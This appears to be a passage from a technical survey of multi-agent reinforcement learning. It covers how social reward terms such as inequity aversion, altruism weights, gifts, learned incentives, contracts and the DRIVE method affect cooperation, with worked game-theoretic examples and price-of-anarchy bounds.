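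Levelling down becomes more likely when agents differ in what they can earn. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) trained ten agents in a version of Harvest where an apple was worth 1.5 to half of them and 0.5 to the rest. Under inequity aversion, the low earners fell behind whatever they did, received heavy penalties and stopped moving. When Demir and colleagues instead penalised departures from an equal ratio of rewards, the low earners aimed their beams at the high earners. In this version, a beam removed its target for 25 steps.

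The remedy measures where each agent's running total of reward falls between the lowest and highest values it has reached so far, and compares agents by these positions. It also gives heavier penalties to agents with more influence. Both groups then harvested, and the targeted attacks stopped. But two agents can now count as equal even when one earns three times as much as the other. Whether that is acceptable depends on why the designer wanted equality.

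### Is equality the goal or a means?

A company that owns all the agents cares about their total reward, so equality matters to it only if penalising unequal rewards also raises that total, for example by leading agents to clean rivers or avoid overharvesting orchards. If the agents act for different people, how rewards are divided is part of the intended objective.

Penalising unequal rewards is an unreliable way to make agents cooperate, because selfish agents can earn equal rewards too. In two-agent experiments by Wei and colleagues, selfish agents in Harvest had an equality score of 0.99 while they depleted the orchard. Inequity-averse agents had a slightly lower equality score (0.93) and earned less in total (0.43 per step instead of 0.49), though this comparison used a single random seed. In Cleanup, inequity aversion raised equality from 0.34 to 0.60, but the amount of cleaning hardly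 changed. Equality rose mostly because the agent that did not clean left more apples for the one that did.

Even when fairness is a goal, the equality score expresses it poorly. The table compares four measures on the two outcomes from the levelling-down example.

| Measure | (10, 4) | (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 14 | 6 |
| Reward of the worst-off agent | 4 | 3 |
| Geometric mean | 6.3 | 3 |
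| Equality | 0.79 | 1 |

Only the equality score ranks (3, 3) first. The worst-off agent's reward and the geometric mean (here the square root of the two rewards' product) are both higher when the same total is split evenly, but neither improves when one agent's reward falls and no other's rises. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) aims for fairness and reports both measures. In its four-agent Cleanup, training on the group's reward led one agent to monopolise the apples while another mainly cleaned. The paper's method beat the alternatives on both measures.

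In Mohamed and colleagues' Cleanup experiments, agents that gained from the others' rewards earned 1,530 as a group, compared with 1,353 for the best group of inequity-averse agents. But the poorest agent in the first group got nothing, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. A company that owned all five agents would choose the first group, but if each agent had a different owner, the owners would have good reason to prefer the second.

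### Populations with mixed preferences

Designers usually give every agent the same social term, although one envious agent was enough to police Harvest. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when preferences vary. They used social value orientation, which measures the division of rewards between an agent and the others as an angle,

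θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward),

and the agent pays a penalty proportional to the distance between θ and its target. A target of 0° is selfish, 45° means equal rewards, and 90° means that the others should get everything.

The agents trained in populations of 30, with five drawn at random for each episode. In uniform populations all the agents had the same target, and in mixed ones the targets varied by several degrees around an average. The games were Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. The table shows the uniform populations and the mixed ones with the highest average target.

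| Population | HarvestPatch: return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Agents that targeted equal rewards did little better than selfish ones, and in Cleanup they earned almost nothing. The angle depends only on the ratio of rewards, so agents meet the target just as well with one apple each as with a hundred each.

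Uniformly altruistic populations earned more reward but divided it very unevenly. Agents that all want the others to have the reward can't all succeed, because someone has to receive it. Most of the agents ended up working for the group while a few specialised in taking the reward. McKee and colleagues therefore also compared median returns, which stay low when a few agents take most of the reward. The median return averaged 27.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 in Cleanup for mixed populations, compared with 15.8 and 4.2 for uniform ones.

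The variety itself may not have produced the gain. McKee and colleagues did not train a uniform population at 75°, so the mixed populations may have done well because 75° is a better target than 0°, 45° or 90°. Their comparison among mixed populations gives only weak evidence that variety helps. In HarvestPatch, populations with a wider spread of targets had slightly higher median returns when the average target was high. They found no significant effect of this kind in Cleanup.

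### A guilt term fitted to people

Most designers choose the size of a social term by trying several values, but Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to measure it in people. They used data from 40 participants who chose between a safe payment and a lottery with two equally likely outcomes, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes for a partner as well. The participants regularly rated their happiness. Mehta and Shah estimated how much more a partner's bad outcome lowered a participant's happiness when the participant had made the choice than when the partner had. They used this difference, 1.118, as the guilt weight.

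They then trained two agents that took turns choosing for both. If the chooser picked the lottery and its partner received less than the lottery's average payout, the chooser lost the shortfall multiplied by the guilt weight. Unlike Fehr and Schmidt's guilt term, this penalty applies whether or not the chooser receives more than its partner. When people had chosen for themselves and a partner, they took the safe payment 48.4% of the time.

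| Guilt weight | Safe choices | Total return | Gap between the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% | 22.7 | 2.55 |
| 0.5 | 15.0% | 20.4 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 39.8% | 20.1 | 1.78 |
| 1.118 (fitted) | 45.9% | 18.4 | 1.55 |

The fitted weight came closest to human choices and gave the lowest total return. Mehta and Shah accept the lower return because they aim to match people's choices, not maximise reward. They attribute the selfish agents' higher return to the absence of penalties, which suggests that the totals include the penalties and so overstate how much reward the agents gave up.

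The match is weak evidence that the human data supplied the right weight. The estimate of 1.118 has a standard error of 7.39 and a p-value of 0.44, so the data are compatible with no guilt, and Mehta and Shah therefore treat the estimate as a starting assumption. The units also differ, since the regression measures points of happiness per bad outcome, while the agents' penalty multiplies a shortfall in payment. Safe choices rose with every increase in the weight, and the fitted value was the largest of the four. Mehta and Shah trained each condition with only one random seed. An agent that tossed a coin would choose the safe payment 50% of the time, which is closer to the human rate than 45.9%.

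## Can agents that care about one another do worse than selfish ones?

When w = 0.5, two agents each maximise the pair's total reward, yet they can earn less than a selfish pair, even when each chooses its best reply to the other.

### How caring makes a bad outcome stable

Suppose two robots communicate by radio, and each can use a new protocol, A, or an old one, B. Protocol A works well for any robot that uses it but jams protocol B.

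| | Other uses A | Other uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Use A | 3, 3 | 3, −4 |
| Use B | −4, 3 | 2, 2 |

A selfish agent gets 3 from A whatever its partner does, and at most 2 from B. Both agents therefore use A, and their total is 6, the highest in the table.

Now suppose both agents maximise their total reward and both currently use B, for a total of 4. An agent that switches alone raises its own reward from 2 to 3 but lowers its partner's from 2 to −4, so the total falls to −1. So neither agent switches, although the total would rise to 6 if both did.

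A small weight w on the partner's reward is enough to cause this. Switching alone from B to A raises the agent's own reward by 1 and lowers its partner's by 6, so the agent stays with B once 6w is at least 1 − w, or w is at least 1/7 (about 0.14). Using A together is still an equilibrium, so the result depends on what the agents expect of each other. At w = 0.5, A is the better choice only if the agent thinks its partner is more than 42% likely to use it. If starting beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, both agents start below that threshold 17% of the time and get stuck with B, which never happens to selfish agents.

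Caring made the good outcome easier to reach in the stag hunt because an agent that hunts stag alone hurts only itself. But a robot that adopts the new protocol alone hurts its partner, so the more it cares about that partner, the less willing it is to switch first.

*The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) gives the general reason: when agents care how their moves affect others, more outcomes are stable. One of its examples is about sharing costs. Suppose ten agents share a facility that costs 20, so each pays 2, and another facility that would serve them all equally well costs only 1. A selfish agent would leave to pay 1 instead of 2, and the others would then save by following. But the first agent to leave raises the group's total cost from 20 to 21, because the others still have to pay for the old facility. If it gives the others' costs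 half the weight of its own, the extra 2 they pay between them cancels its saving of 1, so it has no reason to leave and the group can go on paying 20 times what it needs to.

### How bad can the worst equilibrium be?

The price of anarchy measures this kind of loss. In a game about costs, it is the group's total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost possible. A value of 1 means every equilibrium has that lowest total. Both totals count the agents' actual costs, not the costs as a caring agent weighs them.

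Researchers have worked out the price of anarchy for whole classes of games, mostly congestion games, in which agents choose among roads, machines or network links that slow down as more agents use them. The table shows how the price of anarchy changes with c, the weight that each agent gives to every other agent's cost or reward when its own has a weight of 1. With two agents, c = 1 is the same as w = 0.5.

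| Class of games | c = 0 (selfish) | c = ½ | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion, delays rise in proportion to use | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Sharing the cost of facilities, ten agents | 10 | 20 | No limit |
| Choosing resources where duplication is wasteful | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Choosing one machine each from the same set | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |
| Congestion with countless tiny agents | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1 |

The formula for the first row is (5 + 4c)/(2 + c), and for the fourth it is 4/(3 + c). Caragiannis and colleagues proved both for equilibria in which no agent randomises, and Chen and colleagues restate them in these units. Chen and colleagues also proved the bound for sharing costs, which is n/(1 − c) for n agents, and the bound for wasteful duplication. The last row comes from *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2014), a longer version of their work.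 The delays in the last two rows also rise linearly with use.

An example with three agents shows where the 3 in the first row comes from. Each agent chooses between a short route over two links and a long route over three. Each agent's cost is 3 if all take their short routes and 9 if all take their long routes, because they then get in one another's way. If only one agent switches from its long route to its short one, its own cost falls from 9 to 8 but the others' costs rise by 1 in total, so at c = 1 it has no reason to switch. A selfish agent would switch, the other two would follow, and each would end up with a cost of 3.

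Caring helps when there are countless tiny agents, because no single agent's move is large enough to create this trap. If the total cost could be lower, some small change in traffic would reduce it slightly, and an agent that cares about the total would make that change.

These figures are for the worst equilibrium of the worst game in each class, not for the average case. An increase from 2.5 to 3 doesn't mean that typical traffic gets 20% slower when drivers care about each other. In a given network, caring may help, hurt or make no difference, and learning agents may rarely reach the worst equilibrium. The best equilibrium also tends to improve as agents care more. In the first class of games, its cost is at most 2/(1 + c) times the lowest possible, a bound that falls from 2 to 1 as c rises from 0 to 1. Caring thus widens the range of outcomes agents can settle into, and a designer who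 can steer them to a good one may benefit from it.

Chen and colleagues knew of no systematic real-world study of which effect is more common. They expect the answer to depend on the game, how much the agents care about one another and which kind of equilibrium they reach. The kind of equilibrium matters even for the machines in the fourth row. If ten agents choose among ten machines at random, the expected total cost is 19, compared with 10 if each takes a different machine. Choosing at random is an equilibrium however much the agents care, so caring removes the bad outcomes only if each agent settles on one machine.

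Caring about some agents more than others can be worse than caring about everyone equally. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (Bilò, 2013) lets each agent give every other agent's cost a different weight, as long as none exceeds the weight on its own cost. For the games in the first row, this makes the price of anarchy 17/3, or about 5.7. It can reach that value even if each agent counts its friends' costs fully and ignores everyone else's, which is similar to sharing rewards only with neighbours.

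### When only some agents care

A company that runs a fleet of self-driving cars can make its own cars considerate but cannot control other drivers. When only some agents are considerate, the agents' strategies may never stabilise.

*Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* (Hoefer and Skopalik, 2009) gives an example with two identical machines, three selfish agents and one altruist that cares only about the total delay. An agent's delay is 4 if it has a machine to itself, 8 if two agents share the machine, 9 if three do and 11 if four do.

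With two agents on each machine, the total delay is 4 × 8 = 32. The altruist moves to the other machine because that lowers the total to 3 × 9 + 4 = 31. A selfish agent on the crowded machine then moves the other way to reduce its own delay from 9 to 8. Each machine has two agents again, so the altruist moves once more. The other possible arrangements are unstable too, so the game has no equilibrium without randomised choices. An equilibrium with randomised choices exists, as in every finite game, but agents that keep switching to their best reply won't find it.

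The cycle can occur only if there are both selfish and altruistic agents. If all the agents give the same weight to the total, there is always an equilibrium in which no agent randomises. The cycle also requires delays that do not rise in proportion to use. In this example, a third user adds only 1 to each user's delay, which makes crowding attractive to the altruist. Hoefer and Skopalik show that with linear delays, any mixture of agents has an equilibrium of this kind and reaches one if the agents keep making improvements one at a time.

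Even when the agents do settle, adding altruists can increase the total delay. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, study traffic made up of countless tiny drivers, some selfish and some altruistic. The altruists count the delay that they cause others as well as their own. In one example, two units of traffic can use three roads:

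- **Top road:** always takes 2.
- **Middle road:** takes as long as the amount of traffic on it.
- **Bottom road:** always takes 1, but half of the drivers have no access to it.

If everyone is selfish, the drivers without access to the bottom road take the middle one and the rest take the bottom one. Every trip takes 1, so the total is 2. Now suppose the drivers without access become altruistic. Each one on the middle road counts its own travel time of 1 plus another 1 for the delay it causes, so the top road looks just as good. If they all move to the top road, the selfish drivers can move from the bottom road to the middle one, where their trips still take 1. The altruists' trips then take 2 instead of 1, and nobody else's trip is shorter, so the total rises to 3.

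Hill and Brown prove that replacing selfish drivers with altruists never raises the total travel time if the network meets three conditions:

- It can be built up from single roads by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side.
- Selfish and altruistic drivers can use the same routes.
- Drivers can use every possible route through the network.

The example breaks the second condition. Another of their examples breaks the third because drivers cannot combine two particular roads, and making half of the drivers altruistic raises the total from 4 to 5. A fleet operator could check these conditions on a map, but the theorem covers only drivers who are fully selfish or fully altruistic.

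### Partners that take advantage

A caring agent can also help the group while hurting itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent with w = 0.5 gets 0 against a selfish partner, which gets 5. Agents with weights between 0.2 and 0.4 run the same risk, even though two of them cannot sustain mutual cooperation.

Suppose two owners each choose whether to deploy a selfish agent (w = 0) or a caring one (w = 0.5). Two caring agents earn 3 each, two selfish ones earn 1 each, and a selfish agent paired with a caring one earns 5 while its partner earns 0. These are the payoffs of the original prisoner's dilemma, so the social term has moved the dilemma from the agents to their owners, each of whom does better with a selfish agent whatever the other chooses.

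Exploitation can harm both sides when the agents interact over time. Bernheim and Stark (1988) argue in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* that altruism often invites exploitation and leads relatives to act in ways that leave everyone worse off. An altruist may, for instance, take undesirable actions to discourage later exploitation. A parent who expects a child to overspend and then ask for help might lock savings into a poor investment so that there is no money to give.

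Bernheim and Stark add that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they are reluctant to punish betrayals. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two selfish agents can keep cooperating if each threatens to defect forever after a betrayal. A betrayer gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round, so the threat deters betrayal if the discount factor is at least 0.5. An agent with w = 0.3 would not carry out this threat because, against a defector, it values cooperating at 1.5 and defecting at only 1. A pair of such agents would need a more elaborate threat to keep cooperating.

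In *Is altruism bad for cooperation?*, Hwang and Bowles (2012) find a similar effect in a model where group members choose how much to contribute to a shared project. Members can also give up some of their own payoff to punish those who contribute little. They punish out of hostility towards low contributors, and altruism towards everyone weakens that hostility.

The effect can be large. Consider a group of ten in which each member receives 0.2 for every unit anyone contributes, contributing e reduces the contributor's reward by e²/2, and hostility is 0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1. With no altruism, each member gives 0.5, just enough to avoid punishment, and earns 0.875. If members value a unit of reward to the others at 0.3 of their own, they punish only contributions below 0.2, so each gives 0.2 and earns 0.38. Contributions rise again with more altruism, but stay below 0.4 even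 when members value the others' rewards almost as much as their own. In an experiment with American students that Hwang and Bowles cite, more altruistic participants also spent less on punishing low contributors, though the effect was modest.

### Giving more than it is worth

Agents that care about others more than about themselves can all lose, even if no one exploits them. Suppose two agents can each give up 2 units of reward so that the other receives 1. If both do this, each ends up with 1 unit less than if neither had.

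| Own action, other's action | Environment reward | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give, give | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Give, keep | −2 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Keep, give | 1 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| Keep, keep | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an agent that gives loses 2 and the other agent gains 1. If each agent puts weight w on the other's reward and 1 − w on its own, it gives when w × 1 is more than (1 − w) × 2, which is when w is above ⅔. At w = 0.7, each agent gives whatever the other does, so both lose 1. Selfish agents keep what they have and lose nothing. Agents with w = 0.5 also keep what they have, because giving would lower the total reward.

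Congestion games show the same danger. Here each agent puts weight w on every other agent's cost and 1 − w on its own. In the class with a price of anarchy of 3 at w = 0.5, Bilò reports that the price of anarchy rises to 6 at w = 0.8 and grows without limit as w approaches 1. Where agents each choose a machine from the same set, caring lowers the price of anarchy to 1 at w = 0.5, but it is back at the selfish level by w = 0.7 and reaches 3 by w = 0.9.

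A weight tuned in one game can therefore be excessive in another. Wei and colleagues' search selected w = 0.7 for a river-cleaning game, but in the table above, both agents lose when that weight is used in a plain weighted sum. In *The Limits to Altruism*, a survey of the economics of altruism, Povey (2014) separates the motive behind an act from its effect on society and argues that too much altruism is harmful for quite general reasons. Raising w changes only what the agents try to achieve, and whether the group gains depends on the game.

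### What conditional cooperation can fix

Theorists built many of these examples to show the worst that can happen, which is a good reason not to expect such losses everywhere. In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, moderate caring by both agents helps. But the trap in the protocol game can arise wherever a group must change together and the first to change harms those who haven't.

Another reply is that the agents in these examples care about others regardless of how they behave. For social dilemmas, Peysakhovich and Lerer recommend considering strategies that cooperate only under certain conditions. A simple one is to cooperate in the first round and then copy the partner's last move. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent following this rule against a constant defector gets 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round, so it earns only 1 less in total than a selfish agent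 would. Against another agent that follows the rule, it gets 3 in every round. An owner then risks much less by deploying a cooperative agent, and a partner that values future rewards enough has a reason to cooperate.

This works only if the agents meet repeatedly and can tell what their partners did. In a single encounter, the agent has no past behaviour to respond to. On a road with thousands of drivers, it may not know who is considerate, and it can't make room for considerate drivers without also making room for selfish ones. Mistakes also reduce rewards. If two agents copy each other's last move and one defects by accident, they take turns exploiting each other until another mistake breaks the pattern. During that time, each averages 2.5 per round instead of 3.

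Making care conditional on the other agent's behaviour doesn't help when neither agent has behaved badly. Two robots stuck on the old protocol are each avoiding harm to the other, so neither has a reason to stop caring. Likewise, two agents with w = 0.7 that keep giving at a loss see only generosity from each other. A designer could free the robots by switching both to the new protocol at once or by starting their training on it. Lowering w fixes the excessive giving.

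## What happens when agents can change one another's rewards?

In most of the methods so far, the designer fixes a social term before training, and each agent applies it regardless of how the others behave. Another approach is to let agents reward and penalise one another. An agent can then reward a partner for cooperating and stop when the partner defects. Lupu and Precup (2020) introduced this idea to the field as peer rewarding in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

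When one agent gives reward to another, the effect depends on whether the sender loses what the recipient gains. If it does, the reward is transferred and the group's total stays the same. If no agent loses anything, the group receives extra reward that did not come from the task, so the agents' rewards can rise while they do the task no better, or even worse.

### Gifts

Lupu and Precup gave ten agents in a shared orchard a "gifting beam" in addition to the beam for tagging. Each use sent a reward of 1, split equally among the agents in range. They compared three rules:

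- **Zero-sum:** the sender loses 1 for every gift.
- **Fixed budget:** each agent can send 40 gifts per episode at no cost to itself.
- **Replenishable budget:** each agent can send one free gift for every two apples it picks.

Zero-sum gifts transfer reward between agents, while gifts from either kind of budget create new reward. Between about episodes 1,500 and 3,500, the group without gifts went through the same collapse that Perolat and colleagues had found. Groups with budgets collapsed just as badly. The group with zero-sum gifts dipped only briefly and reached its best performance nearly 2,000 episodes before the others. But all the groups ended up performing about equally well, with the same amount of tagging. The zero-sum group had started tagging earlier, which may explain much of its advantage.

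Lupu and Precup warn that created gifts could draw agents away from the task if the budget is large enough. Their measure of return would not show this, because it counts gifts as well as apples. A budget of 40 could raise the average return by up to 40 without the agents collecting any more apples.

Zero-sum gifts cannot resolve a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) prove in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* that such gifts leave the pure-strategy equilibria of any one-shot game unchanged. Whatever the other agents do, an agent that gives a gift ends up with less than if it had made the same move without giving, so no equilibrium includes a gift.

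Gifts can still affect which equilibrium agents reach. Wang and colleagues found that selfish agents in risky stag hunts learned to hunt together more often when they could send gifts. They attribute this to gifts reducing the risk of hunting. However, both agents choose at the same moment, so a partner's gift adds the same amount to an agent's reward whether it hunts or forages. The gift therefore can't make hunting more attractive than foraging, and the benefit must come from some other effect on learning. In repeated games, an agent can make its behaviour depend on earlier gifts, which can create new equilibria.

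### Learning what to pay for

Ordinary learners have trouble discovering what payments are good for. A payment costs the sender something now, but the recipient changes its behaviour only after further training, often many episodes later. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, designed an agent called LIO that allows for this delay. Each round of training has four steps:

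1. **Play and pay.** The agents play an episode. Each has an incentive function, a neural network that takes in the others' actions and outputs a reward for each of them.
2. **Update policies.** Each agent adjusts its policy to increase its environment reward plus the payments it receives.
3. **Play again.** The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. **Update payments.** Each agent works out how its payments changed the others' policies and how those changes affected its own environment reward. It then adjusts its incentive function to raise that reward, minus a cost for paying.

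Yang and colleagues tested this in the Escape Room, where an agent earns 10 for leaving through a door that opens only while its partner pulls a lever. The partner loses 1 for pulling it, so the pair's best total is 9. Ordinary learners ended up with negative totals, and agents with a simple "give reward" action succeeded only in some runs. Pairs of LIO agents came close to 9. In a two-agent version of Cleanup, one LIO agent cleaned the river while the other picked almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they earned nearly as much as agents trained centrally on their joint reward.

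Most of the reward given this way was newly created rather than transferred from the giver. The designer chooses how heavily the giver's loss in step 4 counts, and Yang and colleagues found that a high weight drove giving to zero before it could have any effect. They set the weight to 0 in the prisoner's dilemma and to 0.0001 in Cleanup. In Cleanup, giving 2 units of reward therefore raised the recipient's reward by 2 but counted as a loss of only 0.0002 to the giver.

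When a LIO agent played the prisoner's dilemma with an ordinary learner, it paid its partner to cooperate and defected itself. With the payoffs used in earlier sections, any payment above 1 makes cooperating with a defector better than defecting. If a payment of 1.5 were deducted from the payer's reward, the payer would end up with 3.5 and its partner with 1.5, both more than the 1 they get from mutual defection. If nothing is deducted, the payer keeps all 5. The partner's shaped reward is still 1.5, but its environment reward is 0, down from 1 under mutual defection.

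### Tokens with a reply

Gifts and LIO rewards go only one way, and the recipient cannot object. *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Phan, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) adds a reply in a method called MATE. An agent that did at least as well as it expected sends each neighbour a token worth a fixed amount x. The neighbour gains x, then sends back a reward of x if its own reward, including the token, is at least as good as it expected, and a penalty of x otherwise. An agent that gains by making a neighbour worse off therefore tends to lose reward.

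*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) analyses how MATE changes the prisoner's dilemma. If both agents cooperate, each receives a token and a positive reply, each worth x. This adds 2x to each agent's reward without taking any from the other. If only one cooperates, MATE creates no new reward but transfers x from the defector to the cooperator. With the usual payoffs, if x is above 1, cooperating is the best choice whatever the other agent does.

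Phan and colleagues report significantly more cooperation than with earlier peer-rewarding methods in three social dilemmas.

### Contracts that any agent can veto

A promise to pay for cooperation gives a partner little reason to cooperate in a single encounter, because the agent that made the promise gains nothing by paying once the partner has cooperated. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, solve this with binding contracts. Before the game, one agent proposes a rule for transferring reward between agents based on their actions. The rule applies automatically if every agent accepts it; otherwise, they play the original game. Willis and colleagues' contracts fix the share of its reward that each agent passes on, while these tie transfers to particular actions.

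For example, suppose the contract makes a defector pay 2.5 to a cooperator. If both defect, the payments cancel.

| Own action, other's action | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 2.5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 | 2.5 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 1 |

Under the contract, cooperating is better whatever the other agent does. Each agent can expect a reward of 3 if both accept and 1 if either refuses, so both have a reason to accept. The contract creates no reward, and if both cooperate, neither agent transfers any to the other.

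Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if agents can observe everything and choose from a wide enough range of contracts, every equilibrium that does not rely on empty threats gives the group its highest possible total reward. The agent that proposes the contract must leave each of the others at least as well off as they would be without one. It can keep the rest, so it does best by making the total as large as possible.

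The same argument implies that the proposer takes the entire gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, the proposer could add a signing fee of 2, which would leave its partner with 1, the same as without a contract, and itself with 5. This matters if the agents have different owners. Limiting the size of transfers would make the split fairer but might lower the total. Letting several agents propose contracts doesn't solve the problem either, because it removes the guarantee of the best total.

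In Cleanup, the contract transferred a reward of between 0 and 0.2 to an agent for each piece of waste it removed, with the other agents each contributing a share. At the top rate, removing five pieces of waste earned as much as one apple. Ordinary training with contracts worked poorly in groups of four and eight because agents misjudged the value of contracts they had not yet learned to respond to well. Christoffersen and colleagues split training into two stages. For the first 90% of training, they imposed random contracts so that the agents could learn how to act under each one. The agents then learned which contracts to propose and accept.

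With this training, groups in Cleanup earned more than selfish agents, agents with gifts, and even a single controller that chose every agent's action. The controller's earnings are not a true upper limit, because the number of joint actions it has to explore grows exponentially with the number of agents.

Contracts also led agents to cooperate where cooperation would otherwise have made some of them worse off. In one test, an ambulance stuck behind slow cars lost 100 units of reward for each step of delay, while each car lost only 1. The cars had no reason to let the ambulance pass until it could transfer reward to them.

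The experimenters wrote the form of each contract by hand, including what it should measure. Christoffersen and colleagues consider this an obstacle in settings where the source of the conflict is less obvious.

### Bad deals

An agent that learns from other agents' payments can end up with a policy that is bad for it. *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) measures this exploitation as the amount by which the agent's return, including payments, falls short of what it would have earned as an independent selfish learner.

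One experiment tested LIO agents in the Escape Room with the reward for leaving cut from 10 to 1.1. Independent learners stayed where they were and scored 0. With LIO, one agent learned to pull the lever in return for rewards from the other. The other agent then stopped giving rewards, but the first failed to unlearn pulling the lever and ended up below 0. This outcome is not an equilibrium, because the first agent would do better by staying put.

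Chelărescu then let agents reject payments. This ended both the exploitation and the cooperation, and both agents went back to scoring 0. In this game, the lever gives a reward of −1 and the door gives 1.1, so both agents gain only if the payment falls in the narrow range between 1 and 1.1. Rejection might work better in games where cooperation is worth more.

An agent that gives reward to another can also end up worse off. In Chelărescu's Cleanup experiment, the apple picker gave reward to the cleaner and ended at about −60, while the cleaner earned about 100. Independent learners earned about 5 each. The default settings of LIO, which Chelărescu kept, probably contributed to the apple picker's loss, because under them the reward an agent gives away counts for almost nothing in its training.

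Agents may also learn to collect rewards from other agents instead of doing the task. Yang and colleagues periodically tested an apple picker's incentive function on scripted partners. Midway through training, the function gave much more reward for removing waste than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. After 40,000 episodes, it was also rewarding misses. Yang and colleagues suggest that the picker's real partner had stopped missing by then, so training no longer maintained the distinction between hits and misses. A new partner could have earned those rewards without cleaning anything.

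Agents could also manipulate one another deliberately. Chelărescu (2021), in *Deception in Social Learning*, imagines an agent in an orchard that rewards the others for exploring less and then keeps most of the apples for itself. This is a thought experiment, but it requires only that the agent can give rewards at little loss to itself and that the others never refuse them. Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop agents from using incentives to exploit others.

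One way to avoid these risks is not to let agents send rewards. In Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, agents affect a partner's reward only through ordinary actions in the game. Each agent keeps a running balance of how much its partner has helped or harmed it, and gets a bonus for returning that help or harm. But the bonus is still a social term, and it can reward an agent for doing harm.

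### When the scale of rewards changes

Suppose a rule fines an agent 3 for defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. Exploiting a cooperator gains the agent 2, so the fine deters it. Multiplying all environment rewards by 10 raises that gain to 20, and a fine of 3 is no longer a deterrent. Without the fine, the two versions of the game give agents the same incentives.

Fixed payments become too strong if environment rewards shrink. When MATE tokens are worth 2 and environment rewards are a tenth of their usual size, two cooperators each earn 0.3 from the game and 4 from tokens. Social terms based on a share of others' rewards avoid this problem because they scale with those rewards.

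Normalising returns, a common training technique, means rescaling them to a standard average and spread. Altmann and colleagues point out that this doesn't fix the problem. Normalising shrinks the gain of 20 and the fine of 3 by the same factor, so the gain is still larger.

Their method, DRIVE, replaces fixed amounts with differences between the agents' own rewards. With two agents, it works as follows:

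1. An agent that did at least as well as it expected tells its partner what reward it received.
2. The partner subtracts that number from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference.
3. The first agent adds the difference to its reward, and the partner subtracts it from its own.

If one agent keeps exploiting the other, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator averages 0. The difference is 0 − 5 = −5, so shaping swaps their rewards, giving the defector 0 and the cooperator 5. The table compares this with MATE when its tokens are worth 2.

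| Own action, other's action | MATE | MATE, rewards × 10 | DRIVE | DRIVE, rewards × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 7 | 34 | 3 | 30 |
| Cooperate, defect | 2 | 2 | 5 | 50 |
| Defect, cooperate | 3 | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Multiplying the rewards by 10 makes defecting the better choice again with MATE, but cooperating stays better with DRIVE at any scale, even if a constant is added to all the rewards.

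Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE and MATE in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two coin-collecting games and an orchard with 12 agents. With stable rewards, the two methods reached similar levels of cooperation in the larger games, and MATE did slightly better in the orchard. The experimenters then changed the scale of rewards during training in four ways: a steady rise, a decay towards zero, a rise in steps and a fading oscillation. Cooperation under DRIVE hardly changed, except for brief dips when the oscillation brought rewards close to zero. MATE sustained cooperation only in the orchard with steadily rising rewards, and elsewhere it sometimes did worse than selfish learners. Its tokens stayed at 1 throughout, so the tests show the drawback of a fixed payment but don't show how MATE would perform if someone kept adjusting it.

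DRIVE has weaknesses too. Swapping rewards trains each agent on its partner's payoff, which amounts to w = 1. In the earlier game, where an agent can give up 2 so that its partner gains 1, the swap would lead both agents to give, and each would end up losing 1. The swap is also complete only if the exploitation continues. If the partner usually cooperates and averages 3, a single defection leaves the defector with just under 3, about what it would have earned by cooperating.

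With more than two agents, DRIVE can increase the total reward. If a defector earns 5 and two exploited neighbours average 0, the defector loses 5 once but each neighbour gains 5, so the total rises from 5 to 10.

DRIVE also relies on agents reporting their average rewards honestly. An agent that understates its average increases its own shaped reward and lowers its partner's, and a defector that drops out of the exchange keeps its reward of 5. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could undermine cooperation. A company that programs every agent can rule this out, but independent owners would have a reason to cheat.

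### Do voluntary payments leave agents' goals unchanged?

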